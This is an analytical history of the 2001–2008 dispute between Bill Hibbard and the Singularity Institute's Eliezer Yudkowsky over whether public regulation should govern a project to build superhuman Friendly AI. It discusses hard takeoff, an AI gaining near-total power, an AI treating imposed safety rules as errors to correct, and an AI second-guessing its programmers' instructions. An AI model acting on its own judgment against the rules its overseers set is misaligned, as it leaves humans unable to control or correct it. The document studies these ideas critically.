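# Early Calls for Public Regulation of the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI Project

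## The Singularity Institute and the question of who should build superhuman AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small American nonprofit that planned to build an AI more intelligent than any human and to design it to want what is good for people. In the spring of 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began to argue publicly that nobody should trust a private team's good intentions with such a project, and that such powerful AI needed government regulation. The Institute's people thought regulation would not work. The argument continued intermittently until 2008, mostly on SL4, a mailing list for people who took the prospect of superhuman intelligence seriously.

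The two sides were arguing about a plan to build superhuman AI and about who had the right to carry it out. Neither side had such an AI or was close to having one.

### The Institute and its plan

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Institute's main theoretical text, was written by its research fellow, Eliezer Yudkowsky. It described over more than 200 pages how one might design an AI whose goals stay benevolent while the AI itself changes. The Institute was small for such an ambitious project. Its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), appealed for $10,000 in donations, which larger donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". One donor had so far pledged $2,000 towards the match. According to the bulletin's full list of donors for March and April 2004, single gifts came to $8,600, including $7,000 from one man, and monthly pledges came to $280. Tyler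 Emerson had become executive director only that March, and volunteers met in an internet chat room on Sunday evenings.

The Singularity Institute intended to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can think about any subject rather than just perform one task. Its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and was looking for more. According to Emerson, the design framework for the AI was nearly finished, but the theory of how to make it benevolent still needed a great deal of work, and programming would wait for that theory. The Institute's policy was not to start a project that might endanger humanity's existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. Emerson named no outside body that would check the proof.

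In the bulletin's question-and-answer column, the Institute gave part of its reason for thinking that so small a group could build superhuman AI. It thought a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI than to advance technologies such as brain-computer interfaces, because AI took fewer resources to start. It also expected AI to arrive first. Yudkowsky was not especially confident of success. When the Institute released a set of design guidelines in 2001, he told the journalist Declan McCullagh that he was choosing the actions with the best available odds, which were not necessarily good (Yudkowsky, 2001, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*).

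### The terms of the dispute

"Singularity" had two meanings that people on the lists often confused. In the Institute's bulletin, it meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by any route, such as AI, genetic engineering, or scanning and emulating a human brain. It could also mean the point after which people can no longer foresee what happens, because minds greater than ours are making the decisions. In an online debate about the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed a comparison in which a posthuman mind stands to a human as a human stands to an insect. An ant can learn where the sugar is in a kitchen, but it can't work out that the family is about to move.

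A seed AI is an AI built to understand and improve its own design. Suppose programmers write a first version that is mediocre at most things but good at reading code. It finds a faster way to search its own memory and rewrites that part of itself. The faster version then finds a flaw in its planning that the slower one had missed. As this continues, most of the AI's intelligence comes to depend on code the programmers didn't write. In the spring of 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group in California, held a weekend on the singularity. The topics list for its *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) included a session on "run-away AI", based on the premise that an AI able to redesign itself could raise its own intelligence and also reprogram its primary goals.

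The Institute's answer to that worry was Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky defined as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. One of his examples of failure is an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone in the process. A human listener would know at once that the person did not want this, because humans share a great deal of mental machinery that they never notice. Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that fully understood that machinery. He ruled out any method that relied on keeping the AI stupid or misinformed, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force, so safety would have to come from the AI's own goals.

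Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or hours, too fast for society to react. Hibbard expected a soft takeoff, in which the same rise takes years or decades. People would then work alongside machines about as capable as a bright child for a long time, and politicians would hear complaints about them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote on the same lists, pointed out in May 2003 that government regulation and careful peer review are potentially relevant in a soft takeoff.

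Yudkowsky also concluded from the fast scenario that the first AI to improve itself past the human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If he was right, whoever set that AI's goals would decide a great deal for everyone else. This is why Hibbard could see a nonprofit with $280 a month in standing pledges as a proper subject for public policy.

### Three policies

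In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message sent to SL4 on 26 May 2003, Hibbard (2003) divided the possible government policies into three: prohibiting AI, allowing it without regulation, and allowing it with regulation.

The first option goes back to Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whose article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared technologies that can copy themselves, first engineered germs, then microscopic robots, and finally machines more intelligent than humans. He proposed relinquishment, meaning not developing a dangerous technology at all. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields, which he thought would only drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He did accept a milder version that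 he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that could replicate itself in a natural environment.

Almost nobody in the exchange between Hibbard and the Institute wanted Joy's policy of relinquishment for AI. Hibbard thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely. Yudkowsky put minus signs beside relinquishment and regulation, and a plus sign beside "selective support", in the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI*. The disagreement was therefore over Hibbard's other two options.

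Hibbard assigned the second option, AI without regulation, to the Institute and to most members of SL4. The label is fair as far as the law goes, but it can mislead because the Institute did not hold that anyone should build whatever they liked. It had committed itself not to begin any dangerous project before proving that the project would be beneficial, but it did not accept that a government should have the power to impose such a condition. Hibbard himself chose the third option, in which a public agency would monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. He admitted that regulation could not guarantee a safe outcome and called it the best of a set of bad alternatives.

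### The House hearing of April 2003

The subject had reached Congress a few weeks earlier, in a hearing on nanotechnology. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee heard testimony on the societal implications of H.R. 766, a bill to authorise up to $350 million for nanoscale research at the National Science Foundation. Kurzweil told the committee that Joy's article had partly inspired the hearing. The other witnesses were Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, the political scientist Langdon Winner, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute.

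Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, used his five minutes to talk about intelligence, which he called the most explosive thing in the universe. Less than a decade, he said, had separated Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb from the need for a system to stop the spread of such weapons. With his time gone, he asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing any known human one. He advised them to pick a number too distant for anyone to hold them to it. The transcript of the U.S. House of Representatives records the answers:

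| Witness | Years until AI surpasses humans |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 26 |
| Vicki Colvin | 45 |
| Langdon Winner | "I hope never" |
| Christine Peterson | 25 to 30 |

Winner then asked why public money should go towards "an eventual race of post-humans". Kurzweil objected that the result would be an enhancement of the human species, not its successor. Peterson said she was surprised that the question had come up.

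The committee's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), gives the range as 25 to 45 years and includes Winner's hope. Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, told a conference that the experts' consensus had been roughly 25 years, but there was no such consensus. Two of the four panelists gave figures near that, and both were long-standing enthusiasts. Colvin, the only working nanoscientist on the panel, gave a figure nearly twice as high and a few minutes later called technology forecasting "a dangerous game". The three estimates, shouted out at the end of a congressman's time, are very weak evidence about when AI would come, but they do show that by 2003 a legislator could ask the question in an official setting and get serious answers.

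The discussion of control that day was mostly about nanotechnology. Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens to hear the evidence and give their views. Kurzweil favoured open debate and said he shared the worry about undue bureaucracy and regulation, although his written testimony had listed oversight by regulatory bodies among the protections society would need. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, feared that the panels would give a platform to "the very nuts" the scientists were trying to overcome.

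Members of SL4 discussed the testimony, and some evidently disliked it. Hibbard's (2003) *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* cited that discussion as a sign that people working towards the singularity may resist regulation as interference with their research. This is an opponent's reading, and Hibbard quoted nobody to support it at that point in the paper.

In Congress, the committee voted down a proposal to reserve 5 percent of the research money for studying societal and ethical effects, a vote that Sherman called shortsighted, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). SpaceNews listed an amendment by Sherman that would include the implications of "non-human intelligence" in research on societal concerns. The House passed the bill on 7 May, and Winner reported with some satisfaction in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in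 Congress* (2003) that it now had a provision for citizens' panels.

Congressman Sherman and the Institute also moved in overlapping circles. The preliminary programme of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003) lists talks by both Yudkowsky and Sherman at a Palo Alto hotel on Sunday 4 May, with Yudkowsky speaking in the morning on the risks of self-improving software and Sherman in the afternoon. Hibbard published his critique five days later.

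### Hibbard and the course of the exchange

Hibbard, who worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, wanted governments to allow superhuman AI. In 2001 he proposed that designers hard-wire such machines to recognise and value expressions of human happiness, and he then wrote a book on how to make AI safe. He therefore attacked the Institute's plan both as a rival theorist and as a citizen asking for oversight, and the two roles are not always easy to separate in his writing.

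The main events ran as follows.

- June 2001: Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 9 May 2003: Hibbard posted his critique to SL4 and to a second list, AGI. Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied a quarter of an hour after midnight.
- 26 to 29 May 2003: Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation in enough detail to make it enforceable. Three days later Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the challenge, and the Institute had its draft rule.
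- 2004: The Institute proposed collective volition, the idea that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and then act on that.
- 2005: Hibbard wrote a second critique, this time of collective volition.
- May 2006: Before a summit on the singularity at Stanford, Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and let it take over the world before governments had time to react.
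- June 2006: The two men argued over a draft chapter in which Yudkowsky had criticised Hibbard's proposal of 2001. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, explained why he had singled Hibbard out when other AI researchers had made similar mistakes.
- 2007 and 2008: Further exchanges followed. The Institute was by then drawing crowds; Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at its second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007.

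## The Institute's case against regulation

Yudkowsky set out his objections to regulation in a policy chapter of about a dozen pages near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, two years before Hibbard attacked them. He argued that Friendly AI should come as soon as the hardware allowed, that governments should neither regulate nor ban AI, and that people who feared bad AI should help a good project. Yudkowsky (2001) had opened a draft for comment that April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and the draft already marked regulation with a minus sign. Hibbard cites the regulation passage as 4.2.1, its number in the web edition; in the PDF it is 6.2.1.

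The chapter begins by comparing risks. An AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone, but so might nanotechnology or biological weapons, and Yudkowsky thought every available course was dangerous. He wanted people to choose the smallest total risk, but he expected many to choose badly. For example, one policy might carry a 20% risk of extinction, while another offers a 5% chance of escaping the danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. Someone who finds every risk of extinction equally intolerable may prefer the second policy, although it leads to extinction about 86% of the time.

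On a mailing list that same April, Eugene Leitl asked whether it was too much for people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* that it was, unless Leitl could explain, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had given for the opposite view, why slowing down reduced the risk. The percentages were only illustrations, so the case for going ahead depends on Yudkowsky's explanation of why slowing down increased the risk.

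### Why waiting would add danger

In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. The total computing power on the internet was growing even faster. Yudkowsky argued that this growth would make it easier to build an AI, because brute force can partly replace insight. He thought it would not obviously make it easier to build a benevolent one, because that also requires the right architecture and a deep understanding of goals, which faster hardware doesn't provide.

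Yudkowsky pictured the arrival of AI as a falling line, rather than the usual rising curve of computing power that one day crosses the level of the human brain. The line stood for how intelligent a researcher had to be to build an AI, and a row of peaks below it stood for the best current projects. As machines improved, the line would sink until it touched the tallest peak, and that project would build the first AI.

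He argues that the ability needed to build an AI falls every year, while the ability needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness stays the same. As long as building an AI is harder than inventing the theory, anybody clever enough to build one is also clever enough to make it safe. Once building an AI becomes easier, some people can build one but can't make it safe, and their number grows every year. Eventually "any good hacker" might be able to build one. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

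Yudkowsky thought that more computing power would also make a hard takeoff faster, and that the AI might be less intelligent when the takeoff began. More computing power would favour directed evolution, in which programmers breed a program through trial and selection instead of designing it. He thought this method made Friendliness harder to achieve. Normally he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of an AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one. With enormous computers and directed evolution, Friendliness could become the largest part of the work, and a project that skipped it would finish first. In those conditions, he wrote, humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

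He also wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. He argued that a benevolent AI could help control nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

The computing argument works well against a law that holds back the best teams while machines keep improving everywhere else, but it is weaker against delay in general. In Yudkowsky's picture, the ablest people are the first to reach the line whenever that happens, so waiting does harm only if they wait and others do not. F also stays constant only while nobody makes progress on the theory. Yudkowsky listed the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness separately from the intelligence needed to apply one, and applying it presumably gets easier once somebody has published it. Delay could therefore make AI safer if researchers spent the time on the theory. The Institute relied on this possibility in 2004,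 when it said that programming would wait until the theory was ready.

The argument's reliance on the lone hacker is also doubtful. According to the LessWrong page *regulation and ai risk*, McGinnis (2010) held that people can do AI research in a garage, which makes it much harder to detect than nuclear work. Scherer (2015) thought regulation might still work, because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in the research. Hibbard had already described the most powerful AIs as running on five-billion-dollar computers that only wealthy organisations could own. If the first dangerous AIs need machines like that, regulators would for a time have only a few conspicuous owners to deal with, and Yudkowsky's chapter has no policy for that period.

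Yudkowsky later gave up part of this reasoning. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described looking back in late 2002 at the "careful arguments" he had constructed for continuing at full speed. He now thought that even the best available project could still kill everyone, because being better than the alternatives would not make it safe, and that he should have refused to proceed until he knew that it was. In the comments, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, objected that a team that solved Friendliness before starting on AI would probably not be first. Another reader answered that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know that the outcome is good.

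By this account, Yudkowsky had abandoned the case for haste some months before Hibbard published his critique, but he had not changed his mind about regulation.

### Researchers, committees and review boards

Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and those researchers to be the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He called this selection of talent the force that already tended towards safety, and said he would rather trust it than a committee. Hibbard took this to mean that regulation was unnecessary, which is a little stronger than what Yudkowsky claimed.

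The selection protects people only if the cleverest team is ahead, is also clever about safety, and cares about it. Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt all three conditions. In the same chapter, he wrote that funding and luck, as well as intelligence, can determine who makes progress. He also treated the ability to accept that Friendliness is necessary as separate from the ability to build an AI.

Yudkowsky's own example of a capable researcher who took no precautions was Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought there had been a tiny but real chance of a hard takeoff when Lenat first switched it on. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded it as a risk. He compared this unfavourably with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously a chance of about three in a million that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and eventually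 wrote a paper to show that it could not happen. Lenat was a leader in his field and Eurisko was new, so this looks like a case in which researchers at the forefront did not think about safety.

Hibbard also objected that the organisations paying for an AI, rather than the researchers, would choose its values. Yudkowsky had conceded something close to this in his advice to companies. He wrote that researchers in a commercial project might have little say over how much time went into Friendliness, and that a firm would not want its data-mining system arguing with the chief executive about layoffs. He therefore recommended that a company which seriously expected to reach superhuman AI start with the tenth of the moral content that would achieve nine-tenths of the effect, though he asked more of a nonprofit such as his own.

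Seven years later he was much less impressed by the field. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a conference lunch with the head of a funded corporate project to build artificial general intelligence, who turned out to be a creationist. He wrote that this was when he really grasped that "there was no test you needed to pass" to start such a project. He thought the top names in mainstream AI now avoided general intelligence because they knew how hard it was, and that the field attracted people who did not. His 2001 claim was about the team in front when AI becomes possible, so the essay does not quite refute it, and he allowed that a breakthrough might bring stronger researchers back. But by his own observation, the selection he had trusted was not yet working. When journalists asked him whether laws should stop people like the man at lunch, he still thought it was too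 early to talk about regulation, partly because he considered such researchers harmless as individuals and dangerous only as a crowd that shares its partial successes.

Yudkowsky began his case against committees by objecting to the kind of rule a committee would favor. He had heard many proposals to make some feature of AI design mandatory, and the feature was always supposed to be "unbreakable", "absolute" or something similar. The model for these proposals was the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid a robot to harm people, make it obey them, and let it protect itself only where the other two laws permit. Yudkowsky thought such rules came from imagining an AI as a hostile person who has to be restrained. He argued that a wish to dominate is a product of human evolution and would not appear in a program by itself. He also argued that if the AI did stop wanting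 to be Friendly, the designers would already have failed.

Yudkowsky also thought that a forced rule would damage the rest of the design. An intelligent AI would treat a rule that conflicted with its other goals as an error and try to correct it. The programmers would then have to add an inhibition to protect the rule, and another to protect the inhibition. Each improvement in the AI's thinking would be a new threat to them. He called this the Adversarial Swamp.

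Yudkowsky expected regulators to remove features his design relied on. In that design, a programmer's statement about what is Friendly counts as evidence about the AI's proper goal, roughly as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If the programmer has made a factual mistake, the AI can work out what she would have said without it. A legislator might see this only as permission for a machine to second-guess its instructions and ban it, which would force the AI to act on the mistake.

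This political forecast rested on proposals Yudkowsky had heard, none of which he traced to a legislature. It counts against regulation only if his theory of Friendly AI was right. If letting an AI reinterpret its goals is dangerous, the legislator has found a real flaw. Yudkowsky granted that somebody might give Congress an excellent grasp of the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone made plans that relied on it. That seems reasonable, though Congress could also ask the researchers to demonstrate their own understanding before anyone relied on it.

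Yudkowsky also considered a review board of prestigious scientists. Such a board would not have to understand Friendly AI better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, to do some good. It would only have to be more competent than at least one leading project. But if there were ten leading projects and the board understood the subject better than only one of them, it would improve that project while imposing its ideas on nine teams that knew better. He also doubted that a committee that could not solve the problem of building AI would be able to solve the problem of Friendliness.

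Checking is often easier than inventing, which weakens this argument. A mathematician can find the flaw in a proof she could never have written. A board that told projects how to build their AIs would do the harm Yudkowsky feared, but one that could only demand evidence or refuse permission to switch on an AI would do much less harm to the nine good teams, mostly by making them wait. It might also do more good than he allowed, because if a single unfriendly superhuman AI would be a total loss for humanity, as he believed, stopping the worst of the ten projects matters a great deal.

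Genetics also offered a precedent for review. In its nanotechnology guidelines, the Foresight Institute pointed to the rules on recombinant DNA that the National Institutes of Health had issued about 25 years earlier. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily kept submitting their research plans for review, and the rules became looser over time. The comparison is limited because the geneticists understood the experiments they were reviewing, while nobody yet had a finished theory of Friendly AI.

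Yudkowsky treated the missing theory as a separate objection. He did not want Congress to pass any theory into law, including the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, because he expected to improve it. He argued that once a theory had legal force, people would fight over it with political influence instead of arguments. He was right that the theory would change. By 2004 the Institute was proposing collective volition, so a statute based on the 2001 text would have become outdated. The objection is weaker against rules that do not prescribe a design, such as a duty to report a project or admit inspectors.

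### What a court could check

Yudkowsky's best argument concerns enforcement. One of the Foresight Institute's guidelines said that a self-replicating device which carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error turns the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can check this fairly easily. Yudkowsky thought an inspector could also check, with more difficulty, whether an AI had certain structural features his theory called for. But the theory also required "unity of will", meaning that the AI and its programmers share aims and have no reason to work around each other. It required the programmers not to deceive themselves about their reasons when they told the AI what was good. He asked how anybody would verify that.

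Yudkowsky compared such a law with one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts so that changing one doesn't break the others. Programmers who understand the idea will try to follow it and can learn to do it better, but those who don't can still split a program into many small files with tidy names, producing code that looks modular and probably isn't. AI had a long record of similar superficial resemblances. He mentioned systems that their makers advertised as having the same architecture as the human brain, but that could not have competed with an earthworm's brain.

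Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and also let a court objectively verify compliance. This is probably true, but a guarantee is a high standard for a law. Speed limits, for example, do not prevent every road death. The Foresight Institute expected enforcement of its own guidelines to be "inherently imperfect" but still thought that unannounced inspections with swift penalties might be better than the alternatives. By May 2003, in the challenge that Hibbard quoted back to him, Yudkowsky was asking only for an enforceable rule that would improve the chances.

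The stricter standard has some merit if one failure is enough to end everything. The Foresight Institute similarly argued that if a ban on nanotechnology were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would develop it anyway. A safety rule that most projects obey may be of little use if a project that ignores it succeeds first. But this problem affects every policy that leaves some projects out, including the one Yudkowsky preferred.

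Instead of legal requirements, Yudkowsky wanted informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing. They could use a list of design features, test problems and performance measures, as long as they did not rely on it alone. Informal judgement can use knowledge that is hard to put into a legal definition. An experienced programmer, for example, can often recognise modular code after reading it for an hour, although she could not write a definition that would hold up in court. I therefore think it is too quick to conclude that the verification argument defeats this proposal too, on the grounds that the project's colleagues won't know whom to press if nobody can tell real unity of will from an imitation.

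But regulators can use expert judgement too. Governments often let panels of experts decide whether a drug is safe enough or a surgeon competent enough, without reducing the whole judgement to a checklist. The argument about courts therefore does not rule out an expert agency with discretion. To rule that out, Yudkowsky had to rely on his weaker argument about review boards.

Informal pressure also works only on people who listen and who let others see what they are doing. Yudkowsky knew that companies would want secrecy. He hoped the Institute would one day employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign other projects' non-disclosure agreements and advise them, because this person would not work on the Institute's own development. In 2001 the Institute's only available expert was Yudkowsky, who could not sign such agreements because he expected to lead its project.

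### Relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky argued that nobody could carry out relinquishment. Bill Joy had written that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that there was no such "we". If humanity were united enough to decide against AI, he argued, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. At best, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. But computing power would keep growing under Moore's law, the regular doubling in what a chip can do. That growth would bring AI within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who proposed to stop the growth of computing first try, as a test case, to get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

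He thought some bans could work. A campaign against human cloning might keep it rare and expensive, which could satisfy its opponents even if a few laboratories continued. He considered AI different because one success anywhere might change everything. He also argued that a failed ban would do harm by driving projects out of public view, stopping the theory of Friendly AI from spreading through universities, and giving the lead to people who cared less about safety.

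Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, also rejected a broad ban, and added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for a country. But he wanted regulatory bodies to support his fine-grained relinquishment. One design he favoured would make tiny replicating machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Yudkowsky did not discuss this middle course. The nuclear comparison fits it better than it fits his own position, because states have not abolished nuclear weapons but have made it very hard for an individual to build one, largely by controlling the materials. Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility of controlling computing hardware but dismissed it, long before the Institute came to ask for government control.

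Yudkowsky preferred selective support, which means choosing the technology you like and trying to speed it up. For the Institute this meant running its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt the same ideas and spreading the text as widely as possible. He thought selective support was more practical than regulation or relinquishment because it begins to help with the first donor, while the other two achieve nothing until their supporters have enough political power.

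The Institute's own project does nothing to slow down a careless one, and it adds another competitor to the race. Yudkowsky wanted a fast-improving AI to pause so that its programmers could catch up. In one example, it would slow its growth after 50,000 unobserved changes and stop completely at 51,000. But he also wrote that the whole process had to be fast enough not to give a significant advantage to a project that ignored Friendliness, and that a project with a smaller lead would have to go faster. In a close race, then, the careful team has to cut short its own checks. An enforceable rule that bound every team could in principle relieve this pressure. Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty when he worried about the project that "cheated", but he did not count it in favour of regulation.

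He ended his case against regulation with an ethical principle. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" does not work well as a way to run a society, and that it stops working as soon as somebody else makes the same claim. He meant people who wanted the state to impose their theory of safe AI. The principle is awkward for the Institute as well, because in the preceding chapter he had argued that a Friendly AI would probably become something like an operating system for the solar system, with the power to prevent anyone from harming anyone else. Anyone who did not want to stay on Earth would receive a six-billionth share of the solar system.

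Yudkowsky denied that this gave power to the programmers. He answered the question of who he was to decide what Friendliness meant with "Absolutely nobody!" He argued that once the AI had grown up, its makers' morality would count for no more than anyone else's, and it would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from a stranger. If the design worked, the programmers really would differ from a politician asking for power. But under selective support, only the programmers would decide whether it worked, and they would have to do so before they let the AI grow up.

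## Hibbard's case for public regulation

Hibbard called for public control of superhuman AI two years before he criticised the Institute. *Götterdämmerung* (Hibbard, 2001), a book draft dated 7 April, includes a chapter on "Public Education and Control", with sections on democracy, public debate and outlaws. The Institute published *Creating Friendly AI* that June, so his call for public control did not begin as a reply to it.

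In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a magazine column summarising the draft, Hibbard (2001) agreed with Bill Joy that a ban would probably fail, because voters would not give up a technology that offered wealth without work. But he thought that once people understood the issues, they would approve a law requiring intelligent machines to love all humans. People already liked safety rules for cars and household chemicals, which made those products serve them better. He was in no hurry, expecting intelligent machines within about 100 years, while Kurzweil expected them in about 30.

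Hibbard imagined these machines developing on the servers of the internet. A person can know perhaps 200 other people well, but a machine that served billions of customers could know all of them and how they affected one another. Networks become more valuable as more people join, so he expected one or a few such machines to outcompete the rest. In the finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2002) predicted that the most successful companies would be those whose chief executives in effect let the machine decide. On this view, a dangerous AI would be more like a telephone company that understands each of its subscribers than a program in a laboratory, which makes it fairly natural to want a regulator.

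In an early paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard also argued for organising in advance. Campaigns for product safety usually start after a product has made people ill or killed them, but he thought a campaign about AI had to start sooner, because superintelligent machines would be able to dominate the debate over their own regulation. In *Public Education and Control*, by then the eleventh chapter of the book, Hibbard (2002) held that machines would serve everyone's happiness only if the public understood the issues and took control of the design.

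Hibbard wanted the law to bind the people who built intelligent machines and to dictate the goals they gave their machines. He did not think laws could govern the machines themselves and, like Yudkowsky, he rejected Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He wrote that laws are always ambiguous and need judges, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Laws for builders would be ambiguous too, and builders can hire lawyers, but human judges can at least understand the arguments of human lawyers.

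### The political argument

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard posted a critique with four numbered objections to the Institute's theory, the first of which is political.

1. The singularity will completely change who has power over whom.
2. People and institutions that are powerful now will know this, and will try to steer the singularity so that they stay powerful.
3. The largest AIs will be the most dangerous, and the corporations and governments that build them will choose their values. Corporations will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.
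4. The public can defend itself against such organisations only through broad political movements and elected government.

Hibbard concluded that a strong public movement must push government to regulate AI, and that this regulation must include an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared these rules to the ones that stop companies from selling dangerous products or polluting.

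*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) explains why an agency would need a mass movement behind it, which Hibbard had not done in 2003. It argues that in a democracy, the popular will decides the questions people care about, and lobbyists usually decide the rest. Without public attention, an AI agency would presumably end up working for the companies it was meant to control.

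Hibbard expected governments to want AI of their own for military power, but he also relied on them to restrain its owners. The agency's hardest case would therefore be its own government's armed forces. Hibbard hoped for an early ban on intelligent weapons, like the ban on biological weapons, and thought the military could still use benevolent machines for medicine, management and humanitarian aid. This would probably not appeal much to a defence ministry that believed its rivals were building machines that were not benevolent.

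Yudkowsky answered within hours. Hibbard had remarked that history warns against trusting the good intentions of individuals, and Yudkowsky replied that it also warns against trusting the good intentions and competence of governments. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He attacked the third premise in particular. In his view, a company that tried to build an AI to maximise its profits would instead get a machine that did something nobody had intended, and the company would die with everyone else. He said that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly.

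If Yudkowsky was right, the public and the company have no conflict of interest for a vote to settle. But he also had to assume that a person skilled enough to control an AI's values would not use the skill selfishly. He said he found it hard to believe that anyone capable of learning that art would do something "so small and mean" with it. This is a judgement about the character of very able people, and Hibbard had just said that history shows we should not rely on such judgements.

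The danger of accidents is also a good reason to regulate. Most rules about cars and household chemicals exist because of accidents, and few people think the manufacturers intend harm. To oppose regulation on these grounds, Yudkowsky also had to claim that no useful rule was available, and he did. He could imagine rules simple enough for someone without a deep understanding of intelligence to follow safely, perhaps handed down from after the singularity, but he could not write them himself. He wrote that his guidelines could make researchers safe only if they understood enough to have written the guidelines from scratch.

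Hibbard replied on 11 May that he had never called AI safety a sure thing, but that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without a successful political movement. He repeated that an AI built for profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill a great many people. He did not address the claim that such owners would fail to get what they wanted. The two men were discussing different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky said that if the subject was influential software that could not rapidly improve itself, he might dismiss the whole matter as ordinary politics.

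### Why a private project could not stay private

The Institute might have answered that it was neither a corporation nor a government. Hibbard accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many would want their AI to serve everyone, but he did not think their intentions would matter for long. They might publish the idea, letting anyone use it, or they might already work for a wealthy organisation or sell to one. If they did none of these things, a government might seize the research and forbid them to publish it.

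Yudkowsky replied that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price". That addresses the concern about a sale, but powerful organisations could still get the work in other ways, and the Institute itself wanted to spread its theory as widely as possible. Hibbard added that nobody had managed to keep an important algorithm secret for long, and that powerful organisations would certainly get hold of the essential ones. This argument is good if rivals have time to copy the algorithm, but in a hard takeoff they may get it too late to catch up with its builders.

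Hibbard's 2003 example of government seizure was 1970s research on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. He named no one until his second critique, *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard 2005). There he wrote that if the Institute reached true AI first, the U.S. government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. It might first invite them to cooperate if they could get security clearance. He said this was "exactly what happened" to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus who had applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

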